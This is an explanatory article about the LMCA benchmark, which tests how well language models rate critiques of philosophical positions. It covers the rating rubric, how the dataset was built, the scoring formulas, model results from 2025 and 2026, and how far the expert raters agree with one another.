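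The rubric explains centrality and strength as changes in a reader's confidence. Suppose the reader is completely convinced of a position. If a critique has a centrality of 0.5, refuting the claims it attacks would cut the reader's confidence in the position from 1 to 0.5. A strength of 0.5 means the critique halves the reader's confidence in the attacked claims. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, the share of the position that the critique refutes.

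In an example from the rubric, the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either is. The chance that X and Y are both false is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Z has a 75% chance of being true. If a critique refuted X, only Y could make Z true, and the chance of Z would fall to 50%. This loss of 25 percentage points is a third of the original 75, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. An attack on both X and Y has a centrality of 1.

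Now suppose the critique only halves the chance of X, so its strength is 0.5. The chance of X falls to 25%, and the chance of Z falls from 75% to 1 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 62.5%. This drop of 12.5 points is one sixth of 75, which matches 1/3 × 1/2. The match is exact because the chance of Z is y + x(1 − y), where x and y are the chances of X and Y, so each percentage point taken off x lowers the chance of Z by the same amount.

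The multiplication is less exact when a critique attacks several claims at once. If the critique halves the chances of both X and Y, the chance of Z falls to 1 − (0.75 × 0.75) = 43.75%, a loss of about 42%, whereas multiplying a centrality of 1 by a strength of 0.5 gives 50%. The rubric presents its definitions as rough, and this gap is small compared with the uncertainty in a human rating.

When the position is an argument, the product applies to the change the argument makes in the reader's confidence in its conclusion. If the argument would raise that confidence from 40% to 60%, a critique with a product of 0.5 should leave it at 50%.

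Adding bad points to a good critique normally doesn't change the product of its centrality and strength. Suppose a critique that refutes X adds a failed attack on Y. Its centrality rises to 1 because it now attacks both claims, but its strength drops to 1/3, so the product is still 1/3. A critique with nine wrong arguments and one right one should get the same product as the right argument alone, but lower correctness. In a live debate, the wrong arguments might well turn the audience against the speaker.

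Raters often cannot tell how to divide a critique between the two dimensions, the strength of the attack and the centrality of the claim it attacks. Suppose a critique says that approval voting lacks an extremely important property, but the property turns out not to matter much. One rater could see this as a weak attack on the central claim that approval voting has all the important properties, while another could see it as a successful attack on the minor claim that it has this particular property. Multiplying strength by centrality gives a low score in both cases.

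Two experts who rated a real critique of approval voting also disagreed on its centrality and strength but nearly agreed on the product of the two. One gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, a product of 0.34, and the other gave it 0.34 and 0.94, a product of 0.32. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare ratings on these dimensions.

The rater starts the overall rating from the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation surrounded by rambling and mistakes might get 0.5 instead of 1. According to Epoch AI, the published LMCA score uses only the overall ratings. It therefore partly rewards models for judging presentation as the experts do.

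### Rules for difficult cases

The rubric also has rules for cases where sensible raters might disagree. Under these rules, raters read the position fairly literally. For example, a text might claim only that the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. The objection that the single transferable vote elects more extreme candidates then has a centrality of 0, because the text doesn't claim that the system is better overall, even though most people who make the claim about tactical voting probably believe that too.

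If a position is still ambiguous after a literal reading, raters should give most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. If two readings are equally plausible and the critique refutes only one, it should get a very low score. If the reading that favours the critique is much more plausible, the score should fall between what the critique would get under each reading, with the unfavourable reading counting for somewhat more than its probability.

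Under this rule, a critic may have to refute several versions of a claim to get a high score. This makes vague positions somewhat harder to critique successfully than clear ones. Cooper and colleagues tried to avoid extremely unclear position texts, but they say significant ambiguities often remain.

A critique gets little or no credit for a point that is already "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position obviously knows it and could accept it without changing their mind. In the rubric's example, a position recommends a policy because it has a certain advantage. Replying that the policy could have other downsides, without naming any, should usually get a strength of 0. The same reply would score higher against the claim that we should adopt every policy with that advantage, since whoever makes that claim seems to have overlooked that the downsides could be larger than the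 advantage.

A rater should score an objection by its effect on someone who has never thought of any objections to the position, regardless of what the rater knows or how often they have heard the objection.

Appeals to authority don't count towards strength. If a position defends dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different, the reply that most philosophers reject dualism should get 0 unless it also gives a reason why dualism is false. Ignoring expert opinion is a controversial way to decide what to believe, because expert opinion can be good evidence. It makes more sense for grading arguments, since a report of what philosophers think doesn't show whether their reasons are good.

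Bare disagreement gets a low score. If someone claims that 10% of people is not many, replying that 10% is quite a lot adds nothing without explaining why it is a lot in that context. A confident tone doesn't make an argument stronger either. "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" are equally strong if the reasons behind them are the same, though the more confident version may lose marks for correctness.

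A critique should get a somewhat lower strength score if the position it attacks is easy to repair. Proposed methods and experiments are an exception. If someone proposes an AI safety technique and a critique finds an obvious loophole, the critique should still get a high score even if the loophole is easy to close. The rubric doesn't include a reason for this exception, but a technique with an open loophole could do harm if someone used it as written.

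### How the researchers built the dataset

The position texts range from one line to essays of many pages. For the version in the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and 28 from other datasets, including transcripts of competitive debates. The researchers wrote 27 themselves, and models wrote most of the text of another 68.

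The topics include ethics, politics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and AI safety. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early release, states that only a small minority of the items concerned the fields the dataset's creators cared about most, such as AI safety and decision theory, and that they planned to increase that share.

Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the paper's version. The researchers generated a large number, had their best model judges rate them all, and kept critiques on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the best judges rated highly, including ones that did not deserve the high rating. A person made the final selection from both groups, looking for variety and interest.

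Selecting critiques this way makes the dataset harder because it removes obvious cases. It also makes the model-written critiques unrepresentative of what models write. A model whose mistakes resemble those of the judges used for the selection may score lower on LMCA than it would on randomly chosen critiques.

The researchers hid the source of each critique from the human raters, except in some early ratings. Raters usually spent about 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and critique, and sometimes more than half an hour on a longer pair. When their ratings differed widely, they discussed the case, and the dataset includes both the original and revised ratings. Emery Cooper, the main rater, also rechecked her ratings that differed most from those of the strongest model judges.

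The paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026 the dataset had grown by about half, to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings, according to the announcement by Cooper and colleagues. The average number of ratings per critique fell from 1.53 to 1.46, so most of the new critiques probably have only one rating. Emery Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, which would have taken about 240 hours at ten minutes each.

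### Whether style gives away the rating

Hiding the source of a critique does not hide its style, and Cooper and colleagues admit that it is often obvious when a model wrote one. Because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, a model grading critiques could take the shortcut they warn about and mark down that style.

At least one untrained model made the opposite mistake and overrated poor critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training on the experts' ratings, it gave none of them a score that high.

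The untrained model may have given higher ratings to fluent, confident writing. The researchers had also deliberately included model-written critiques that model judges overrated, which could also explain the difference. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Both the trained and the untrained model rated reworded critiques nearly the same as the originals, so learning to distrust models' writing style can hardly explain all of the improvement. But rewording may preserve other clues, such as the order of a critique's points or the kinds of objection it raises.

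Translation into Mandarin removes more of the original style. On the translated critiques, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five training and test splits the researchers tried. Longer training seemed to help. In the one split where they tried it, the error on Mandarin critiques was 0.055, compared with 0.098 for the untrained model. A more direct check would be to score models only on the model-written critiques, where style varies less and a judge needs something else to tell good critiques from bad ones.

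## Turning expert ratings into a model's score

After experts rate the critiques in LMCA, a model rates the same critiques, and a formula turns the two lists of ratings into a single score for the model. Several formulas look reasonable, but the choice of formula can change which model scores best. In the invented example below, an expert and three models rate four critiques of the same position.

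| Critique | Expert | Constant model | Generous model | Dismissive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The constant model gives every critique 0.3, which happens to be the expert's average, and it could do this without reading any of them. The generous model gets the order right but overrates the three weak critiques. The dismissive model matches the expert's ratings of the weak critiques exactly but underrates the only strong one. Someone who wants help finding good arguments would probably choose the generous model.

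### Squared error

A common formula is the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between the expert's and the model's ratings of each critique, so lower is better. The constant model scores best at 0.125, followed by the generous model at 0.154 and the dismissive one at 0.160.

Cooper and colleagues had the same problem with real models in 2025. Only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall ratings than a program that always gives the dataset's average, a bit over 0.3.

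Part of the reason is that squaring gives large errors much more weight. An error of 0.8 counts 16 times as much as an error of 0.2, so a model that is often wrong scores better if it avoids extreme ratings. Suppose the experts rated every critique either 0 or 1, and a model picked the right rating in 80% of cases. If it answered 0 or 1, its mean squared error would be 0.20. If it answered 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error would fall to 0.16, although it would still lean toward the right rating in only 80% of cases. A model that was right only 60% of the time would have an error of 0.40 if it answered 0 or 1, and 0.25 if it rated everything 0.5.

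This is a good feature for probability forecasts, because a forecaster who is unsure should say so. But an LMCA rating of 0.5 means that a critique poses a significant problem for the position, not that the rater is unsure.

Squared error also rewards a lucky guess about the average rating. A model that barely understands the critiques may give nearly all of them the rating it expects a typical critique to deserve. If that guess is 0.6 and the experts' average is 0.3, its mean squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 higher than if it had guessed 0.3. Cooper and colleagues say they don't want to measure how well a model knows the average quality of the critiques in a dataset.

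Averaging the differences without squaring them removes the reward for timid answers in the 80% example, where the definite answers would have an average error of 0.20 and the timid ones 0.30. But a model can still gain from a lucky guess at the typical rating. In the table, the dismissive model does best under this formula, with an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the constant model and 0.35 for the generous one. Three of the four critiques are weak, so matching the expert's exact ratings of them outweighs missing the strong one. Adding more weak critiques that any model could recognise would make this worse, whereas adding questions with correct answers to a multiple-choice test never makes the result less informative.

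Researchers can reduce these problems by adjusting each model's ratings to have about the same average and spread as the experts'. They can also use only the order of the ratings and ignore their size.

### Ranking critiques of the same position

The simplest measure of order that Cooper and colleagues describe uses each pair of critiques that address the same position and have different expert ratings. The model's loss is 0 if it prefers the same critique as the expert, 1 if it prefers the other one and 1/2 if it rates them equally. The pairwise ranking error rate averages this loss over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. It is essentially Kendall's rank correlation, a statistic for comparing two orderings, on a different scale. An error rate of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

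To rank models, they used a refined version, the weighted pairwise ranking error rate, which weights each mistake by the gap between the expert's two ratings. If the expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the model's penalty is 0.02 for reversing them, 0.01 for rating them equally and zero for ordering them correctly. If the expert rated them 0.95 and 0.05, the penalty for reversing them is 0.90. Cooper and colleagues argue that mistakes about nearly equal critiques matter less and are less certain to be mistakes at all.

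The paper's general formula for ties contains a mistake. It takes half the difference between the model's two ratings, which is always 0 in a tie and contradicts the 0.01 in the paper's example. The correct loss is half the difference between the expert's ratings. A program that followed the printed formula would give a perfect result to a model that rated every critique the same.

The invented example has six pairs. The generous model orders them all correctly, so its loss is 0. The dismissive model ties B with D, which adds half of 0.8 to the total, and reverses C and D, which adds 0.7. Its loss is (0.4 + 0.7)/6 = 0.18. The constant model ties every pair and has a loss of 0.23, about what random ratings would get on average.

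Weighting by the gap assumes that a gap of a given size means the same everywhere on the scale, but Cooper and colleagues' experience suggests that it doesn't. When raters discussed their ratings of strength, a difference such as 0.01 versus 0.1 usually had a clear reason, but they sometimes found no concrete reason for much larger differences in the middle of the scale. The formula therefore gives less weight to some distinctions that the experts could explain than to some that they couldn't.

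The measure also discards a lot of data. Of the 442 positions in the 2025 version of LMCA, 163 had only one rated critique, so they provided no pairs. Many others had only bad critiques, which made the results noisy.

The loss also doesn't measure how accurately a model rates a critique on its own. Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the worthless reply to the Aunt Dahlia text. If it had given the sound reply 0.95, its loss on that pair would have been 0. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use a model to judge a single new critique, because there may be nothing to compare it with.

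### The custom weighted loss

Cooper and colleagues' second measure, the custom weighted loss, compares the ratings themselves and uses all seven dimensions of the rubric. If the expert rated the critique's clarity 0.5 or higher, the loss is

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

where each name stands for the absolute difference between the expert's value and the model's. For centrality and strength, this means the difference between the two products. If the expert rated clarity below 0.5, the loss is

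0.5 × overall + 0.5 × clarity,

because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably rate its strength or correctness.

The table applies the formula to Claude Opus 4's rating of the mistaken Aunt Dahlia reply, using Emery Cooper's ratings for comparison.

| Rating | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
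| Centrality × strength | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The total is 0.73, about three times the model's average loss of 0.242 on the whole dataset.

Two of the formula's six terms carry 70% of the weight, and they largely measure the same thing. The overall rating has half the weight, and the product of centrality and strength has a fifth. Raters start from that product when they choose the overall rating, so a model that wrongly thinks a critique refutes its target will usually lose points on both.

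The cut-off for clarity also makes the loss jump. Suppose the expert and the model agree on everything except clarity, which the model rates 0.9. If the expert rated it 0.50, the loss is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. If the expert rated it 0.49, the loss is 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.21.

A larger problem is that the custom weighted loss uses absolute differences, so it still depends on whether a model's typical rating matches the experts'. This can matter when researchers test one model before and after training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources. They used this loss on 747 LMCA critiques as one of their checks for wider changes in the models. If such training also made a model's ratings more moderate, its loss could change even if it still put the critiques in the same order.

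### Correlation with the experts

The LMCA score in the Conceptual Reasoning Index uses neither of these losses. It is the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If h is the experts' average rating of a critique, m is the model's rating of it, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages of these over all critiques, the score is

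100 × Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²),

where Σ means adding up over all the critiques. For most critiques the experts' "average" is a single person's rating, nearly always Emery Cooper's.

The generous model in the invented example scores 100, because each of its ratings is 0.5 plus half the expert's, and Pearson correlation doesn't change when ratings are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount. The dismissive model scores 20. The constant model, whose strategy beat most models on squared error, has no score because the formula would divide 0 by 0.

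Pearson correlation also depends less on the exact ratings of weak critiques. Changing the model's rating of a critique affects the numerator in proportion to h − h̄, the difference between the expert's rating and the average expert rating. If the average is 0.3, this difference is 0.7 for a critique the expert rated 1 and −0.3 for one rated 0, so the strongest critiques have the most influence.

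The correlation is calculated across critiques of different positions, while the ranking measures compare only critiques of the same position. Suppose an expert gives 0.1 and 0.2 to two critiques of one position, and 0.8 and 0.9 to two critiques of another. A model that answers 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 has reversed both pairs, the worst possible result on the ranking measures, but its correlation score is 96. The model deserves some credit, because it may have recognised that the second pair is much stronger. But if critiques on some topics happen to be better in this dataset, it could also have relied on the topic, which doesn't help when the critiques being compared are of the same position.

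Like the generous model, a model could score 100 and still rate mediocre critiques as excellent. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues wrote that they were "not yet sure" which metric was best, and each seems to suit a different use. The ranking error suits choosing among several objections to one text, while the custom weighted loss is closer to what someone needs if they want to take the ratings at face value.

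### Results in 2025

The 2025 paper ranked 42 models by weighted pairwise ranking error, using Emery Cooper's ratings of 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with a loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. The loss for random ratings should average half the gap between Cooper's ratings of the two critiques, so the average gap was about 0.35. GPT-5's loss was a little under a quarter of that. The weakest models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than random.

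Within each company, newer and larger models usually judged arguments better. There were small exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose loss of 0.111 was slightly worse than the 0.103 of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overall trend was not obvious in advance. Cooper and colleagues had considered that developers might train newer models harder to please their users, which could damage the models' judgement. Safety training might also make a model reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers often need to do.

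The paper also reports custom weighted losses, averaged over 933 critiques. It scored 28 models both ways, and the table shows where five of them ranked among the 28.

| Model | Weighted ranking error | Rank | Custom weighted loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 3 | 0.222 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 12 | 0.375 | 23 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 22 | 0.312 | 11 |
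| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 28 | 0.358 | 18 |

The same four models lead both rankings, but the choice of formula makes a large difference further down, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 nano almost exactly trade places. A model that ordered critiques well but overrated most of them would show the same pattern as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the published averages can't confirm that this happened. The rankings also differ in more than their formulas, because the custom weighted loss includes critiques that have no partner to compare with and requires ratings on all seven dimensions.

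### Results in 2026

Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect judgement would score about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings contain noise. They report that the highest scores were still well below that by August 2026. Extrapolating from past scores, they loosely expect LMCA to start losing its ability to separate the top models around August 2027.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. Even with perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench, Claude Opus 5 would have needed 56 on LMCA to reach that total. Its actual LMCA score must be higher, since no model was close to perfect on ACCoRD.

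It is hard to tell how much models have improved since GPT-5 scored 0.080, because the newer score uses a different formula, averages the experts' ratings where there are several, and covers about 50% more critiques.

### Extended thinking

The 2025 paper compared ten pairs of models with and without extended thinking. The weighted ranking error was lower with thinking in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one. On average, thinking reduced the error by about 0.001. The largest reduction was 0.015 and the largest increase was 0.014, both small compared with the uncertainty in the individual scores.

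For six of the pairs, the researchers switched thinking on and off in the same model. For the other four they used separate models, such as Mistral Small and its reasoning counterpart Magistral Small, which may differ in other ways too. In the standard prompt, the researchers told every model to "think step by step", so the models without extended thinking still wrote out some reasoning before they gave a rating, and the comparison shows only what extended thinking added to that reasoning.

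Some results, however, seem to suggest that extended thinking helps. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a loss of 0.094, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4.1, which came out the same month and doesn't use extended thinking. But the two models can differ in many other ways, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.090 with thinking switched off.

Cooper and colleagues were somewhat surprised, because they believe longer reasoning can help a model rate critiques. Their explanation is that developers had trained thinking mainly on problems with checkable answers. The later experiment, in which Qwen 3.6-27B improved after training on the experts' ratings, fits this explanation because it shows that training on conceptual material can help. However, the experiment did not test whether such training makes thinking more useful.

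Reasoning models have made a large difference elsewhere. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended thinking.

It is unclear whether thinking still adds so little on LMCA. Epoch AI notes that the current scores come from models running at their maximum reasoning effort and thinking settings, so there are no scores with thinking switched off to compare them with. If Cooper and colleagues' explanation is right, thinking may now add more for any model whose developers have since trained its thinking on a wider range of tasks.

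## How far the experts agree

A high LMCA score means that a model rated critiques much as a small group of experts did. If other experts would have rated them very differently, the score would be of little use. LMCA therefore rests on the claim that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how good an argument about it is. Cooper and colleagues divide this claim into parts, roughly as follows:

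- On philosophical questions, judging an argument is easier and less subjective than judging the conclusion.
- An argument is easier to judge in context, next to the claims and arguments it responds to.
- Judging one aspect of an argument, such as how central its target is, is sometimes easier than judging the whole.
- Judging arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

They admit that the first three premises are hard to justify in theory. They rely on evidence instead, much of it from critiques that several people rated.

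### A test with six raters

For the main test, Cooper and colleagues used a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23, all without seeing anyone else's ratings. The raters then discussed and revised their ratings during seven to eight hours of meetings, split over two sessions, and spent some more time doing so in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of the substance of the discussion, not just because others disagreed.

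The researchers averaged the revised ratings and measured how far each person's ratings and GPT-5's were from that average. The table gives the results as custom weighted losses, where 0 means perfect agreement.

| Ratings compared with the final average | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| People, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| People, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
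| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

On the whole set, everyone was closer to the average before the discussion than GPT-5 was. On the smaller set, the person furthest from the average was about as far from it as GPT-5 was, although the uncertainty there is large (up to ±0.073 for the people's first ratings).

The comparison favours the human raters, because their own final ratings are part of the average. Each critique had four to six raters, so one person's rating makes up between a sixth and a quarter of the average. If the researchers had compared each person only with the others, the distances after discussion would have been about 20% to 33% larger. GPT-5's ratings were not included in the average or revised after discussion, so it is fairer to compare them with the human raters' first ratings.

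Cooper also rechecked the vast majority of her ratings before discussing them or seeing anyone else's. Their loss against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult model judges' opinions while checking, but these seemed to help much less than simply looking again. Even careful experts apparently overlook a fair amount when they first rate something.

Cooper's 0.123 is near the far end of the range for first ratings, but she worked under different conditions. The other raters usually knew they were rating test critiques, and they rated them at about the same time as each other. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, and she had rated many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. Her figure is therefore probably the best guide to how accurate ordinary first ratings in LMCA are.

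Cooper and colleagues also calculated the weighted ranking error, which compares only critiques of the same position. The human raters' first ratings had errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. GPT-5's figure has an uncertainty of ±0.07, so this result means little by itself.

### Comparisons on more critiques

Three raters had more critiques in common with Cooper than the others did. The next table compares each one's ratings, and GPT-5's, with Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques.

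| Rater | Critiques shared with Cooper | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

The colleagues' losses are between two thirds and four fifths of GPT-5's. The weakest of the 29 models the paper scored this way had a loss of 0.433 on the full dataset. The 52 test critiques also make up a quarter of Oesterheld's sample of 209 and half of Nguyen's sample of 103.

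From these results, Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance. In August 2026, they still described agreement between the raters as high compared with agreement between people and models, but they gave no new losses for the raters. The gap between models and experts has probably narrowed. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a weighted ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 scored 0.080, but on a different sample.

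### Why the raters disagreed

The most persistent disagreements were about what a text meant. For one position text in LMCA, a philosophical blog post by Oesterheld, the raters debated whether a particular claim was the main conclusion or only one of several. One critique attacked an assumption from the beginning of the post, and how central that critique was depended on which reading was correct.

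Vague critiques caused similar trouble. A rater who knows a good objection can easily read it into a critique that only hints at it. Models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, but the next sentences showed a misunderstanding of it, and raters had to decide how much credit the point deserved. They also disagreed about how detailed a critique must be to count as a refutation.

Other disputes came from the background knowledge that raters assumed. One position was that selecting a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the person-affecting view that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. The deafened baby could have grown up hearing, but a child born from a different embryo would have been a different child. Many people find this view attractive at first, which makes the critique look fairly strong, but a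 rater who considers philosophers' serious objections to person-affecting views will give it a lower score. The raters tried to balance the two approaches but did not always weigh them the same way.

Some large disagreements about correctness were easy to resolve because a rater had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong. Disagreements in the middle of the scale were harder to resolve because the raters could not always explain them.

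Teachers have the same difficulty with middling essays. *La loterie des notes au bac* (Suchaut, 2008) describes an experiment in which 66 teachers each marked three economics and social science scripts from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. Each of two regions had its own set of scripts, one originally marked 15 out of 20 and the others 9 and 11. On average, the teachers put the good script at least four points above the other two. The average marks for the two middling scripts differed by only 0.2 points in one region, where the script originally marked 9 came out ahead, and by 0.8 in the other.

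### Disputes that remained after discussion

The discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to at most 0.3 between any two raters. That is still considerable, because Cooper's ratings of two critiques of the same position differ by only about 0.35 on average.

Three disputes remained larger than the rest. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another concerned freedom and poverty. According to the position text, a lack of money, like a lack of ability, makes people less able to use their freedom but not less free, because only active interference by someone else makes a person unfree.

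The critique's example involves two people without legs. One was born that way, and the other lost both legs right after birth to a government that picks its victims arbitrarily. Both live with the same constraint, so according to the critique it is counterintuitive to say that the first is free to walk around and merely lacks the means, while the second is unfree. The critique's conclusion is that freedom depends on a person's situation and not on how the person got there.

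| Dimension | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

All four experts agreed that the critique attacks something essential and makes a single point, but they disagreed about how convincing its example is. Someone who accepts the position could reply that the two people do differ in freedom, because only one of them is a victim of interference. The critique gives such a reader little reason to change their mind beyond the sense that this is odd. Under the rubric, raters judge subjective claims like this by combining their own intuition with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive, which also explains the gap on correctness.

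By the custom weighted loss, Oesterheld's ratings of this critique are 0.40 away from Cooper's, nearly three times the average distance between the two. The three raters other than Cooper were close together. If Cooper had been the only rater, as she is for most critiques in LMCA, the expert rating would be 0.35, compared with an average of 0.63 across all four raters. A model that answered 0.70 would match two of the experts exactly and still be 0.35 away from Cooper.

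Ratings varied even more in the last dispute. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and should relocate households with fair compensation if housing quotas fail. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it for the sake of equality. Oesterheld gave the critique an overall rating of 0.13, Nguyen 0.40, Cooper 0.45 and Kastner 0.70. They disagreed about whether the position had already accounted for this objection. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choices, but the position includes no explanation of why equality should matter more.

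### Testing the premises

The ratings provide only indirect evidence for the first premise, that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. A proper test would also measure how much the same raters agree about the conclusions, and Cooper and colleagues report no such measurement. They mention one critique in the test whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected. After discussion, the raters largely agreed on the critique's strength, which fits the premise but is only one case.

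There is also evidence against the premise. Tobia's *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?* surveyed readers of a philosophy of religion blog, asking 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology to judge two arguments. Both define a being with "maximal greatness" as one that exists necessarily and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. One argument concludes that such a being exists from the premise that it possibly exists, while the other concludes that it doesn't exist from the premise that it possibly doesn't.

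The two arguments have the same form, but people's ratings followed their religious beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 10, theists rated the argument for God's existence 2.43 points higher on average than the argument against it. Atheists rated it 1.20 points lower, and agnostics gave the two similar ratings. Tobia printed both arguments in full because participants in an earlier study by Helen De Cruz saw only titles such as "the argument from beauty", and believers and unbelievers might have had different versions in mind.

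Some of this difference may be reasonable. A theist thinks the argument for God's existence starts from a true premise and the argument against it from a false one, and the survey did not define "strong". The answers about logical validity are harder to defend, because validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Among theists, 88% judged the argument for God's existence valid, but only 65% judged the argument against it valid. The other groups showed no significant difference, but those groups were small.

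LMCA's rubric may protect against this kind of bias because raters judge how much a critique would weaken a position for someone who had found that position compelling. However, two raters who both believe in free will could still overrate the same objections to determinism. A version of Tobia's experiment using LMCA critiques and raters known to hold opposite views would test how well the rubric prevents this bias.

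In support of the premise about context, Cooper and colleagues note that many disputes arose because the position text didn't make clear what its author already knew or which objections a rater should consider. More background would probably have settled some of these disputes, but a longer text can also contain more to disagree about, as Oesterheld's blog post did.

The evidence for the premise about separate aspects is mixed. In the freedom example, the separate ratings show where the dispute lies. But the four people who rated the critique of approval voting nearly agreed on its overall quality, even though their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Cooper and colleagues still rate strength and centrality separately because they found that doing so helped them think about a critique and understand one another's judgements.

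Agreement among raters cannot show that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support the premise that it does by observing that people normally use arguments to decide what to believe about philosophical questions. A study by Marcoci and colleagues provides stronger evidence, since experts usually preferred the argument for the more accurate answer, but it used problems with known solutions.

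### One main rater

The most obvious weakness of LMCA is that one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly everything, so any oversights and unusual intuitions in those ratings affect most of the score. Research on school exams shows how much a mark can depend on who gives it. *Docimologie critique* (Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse, 2004) describes an experiment in which 76 teachers marked the same French essay. Most gave it between 4 and 7 out of 20, but one gave it 0 or 1 and two gave it 12 or 13. Examiners don't always agree with themselves either. When 14 historians marked 15 scripts again after 12 to 19 months, they changed the overall verdict in 92 of 210 cases.

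At first sight, LMCA's raters were no more precise than schoolteachers. In Suchaut's experiment, the marks for a script had a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from its average mark) of 1.8 to 2.7 points, or 9% to 14% of the scale. In the LMCA test, the first ratings were 8% to 13% of the scale away from the final average. The two measures differ slightly but are close enough for a rough comparison.

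The critiques in LMCA, however, differ much more in quality than those scripts did. The largest difference between two scripts' average marks was 4.8 points, or 24% of the scale, while two critiques of the same position differ by about 35% on average. The same amount of noise matters less when the real differences are larger. Much of LMCA's reliability may therefore come from telling very bad critiques from good ones, and it may be much less reliable for comparing two decent ones.

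The usual remedy is to average several people's ratings. In the 1930s the French researchers Laugier and Weinberg estimated how many markers this takes by using the Spearman–Brown formula. If the marks of two people typically have a correlation of ρ (rho), the average of m people's marks has a reliability of

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

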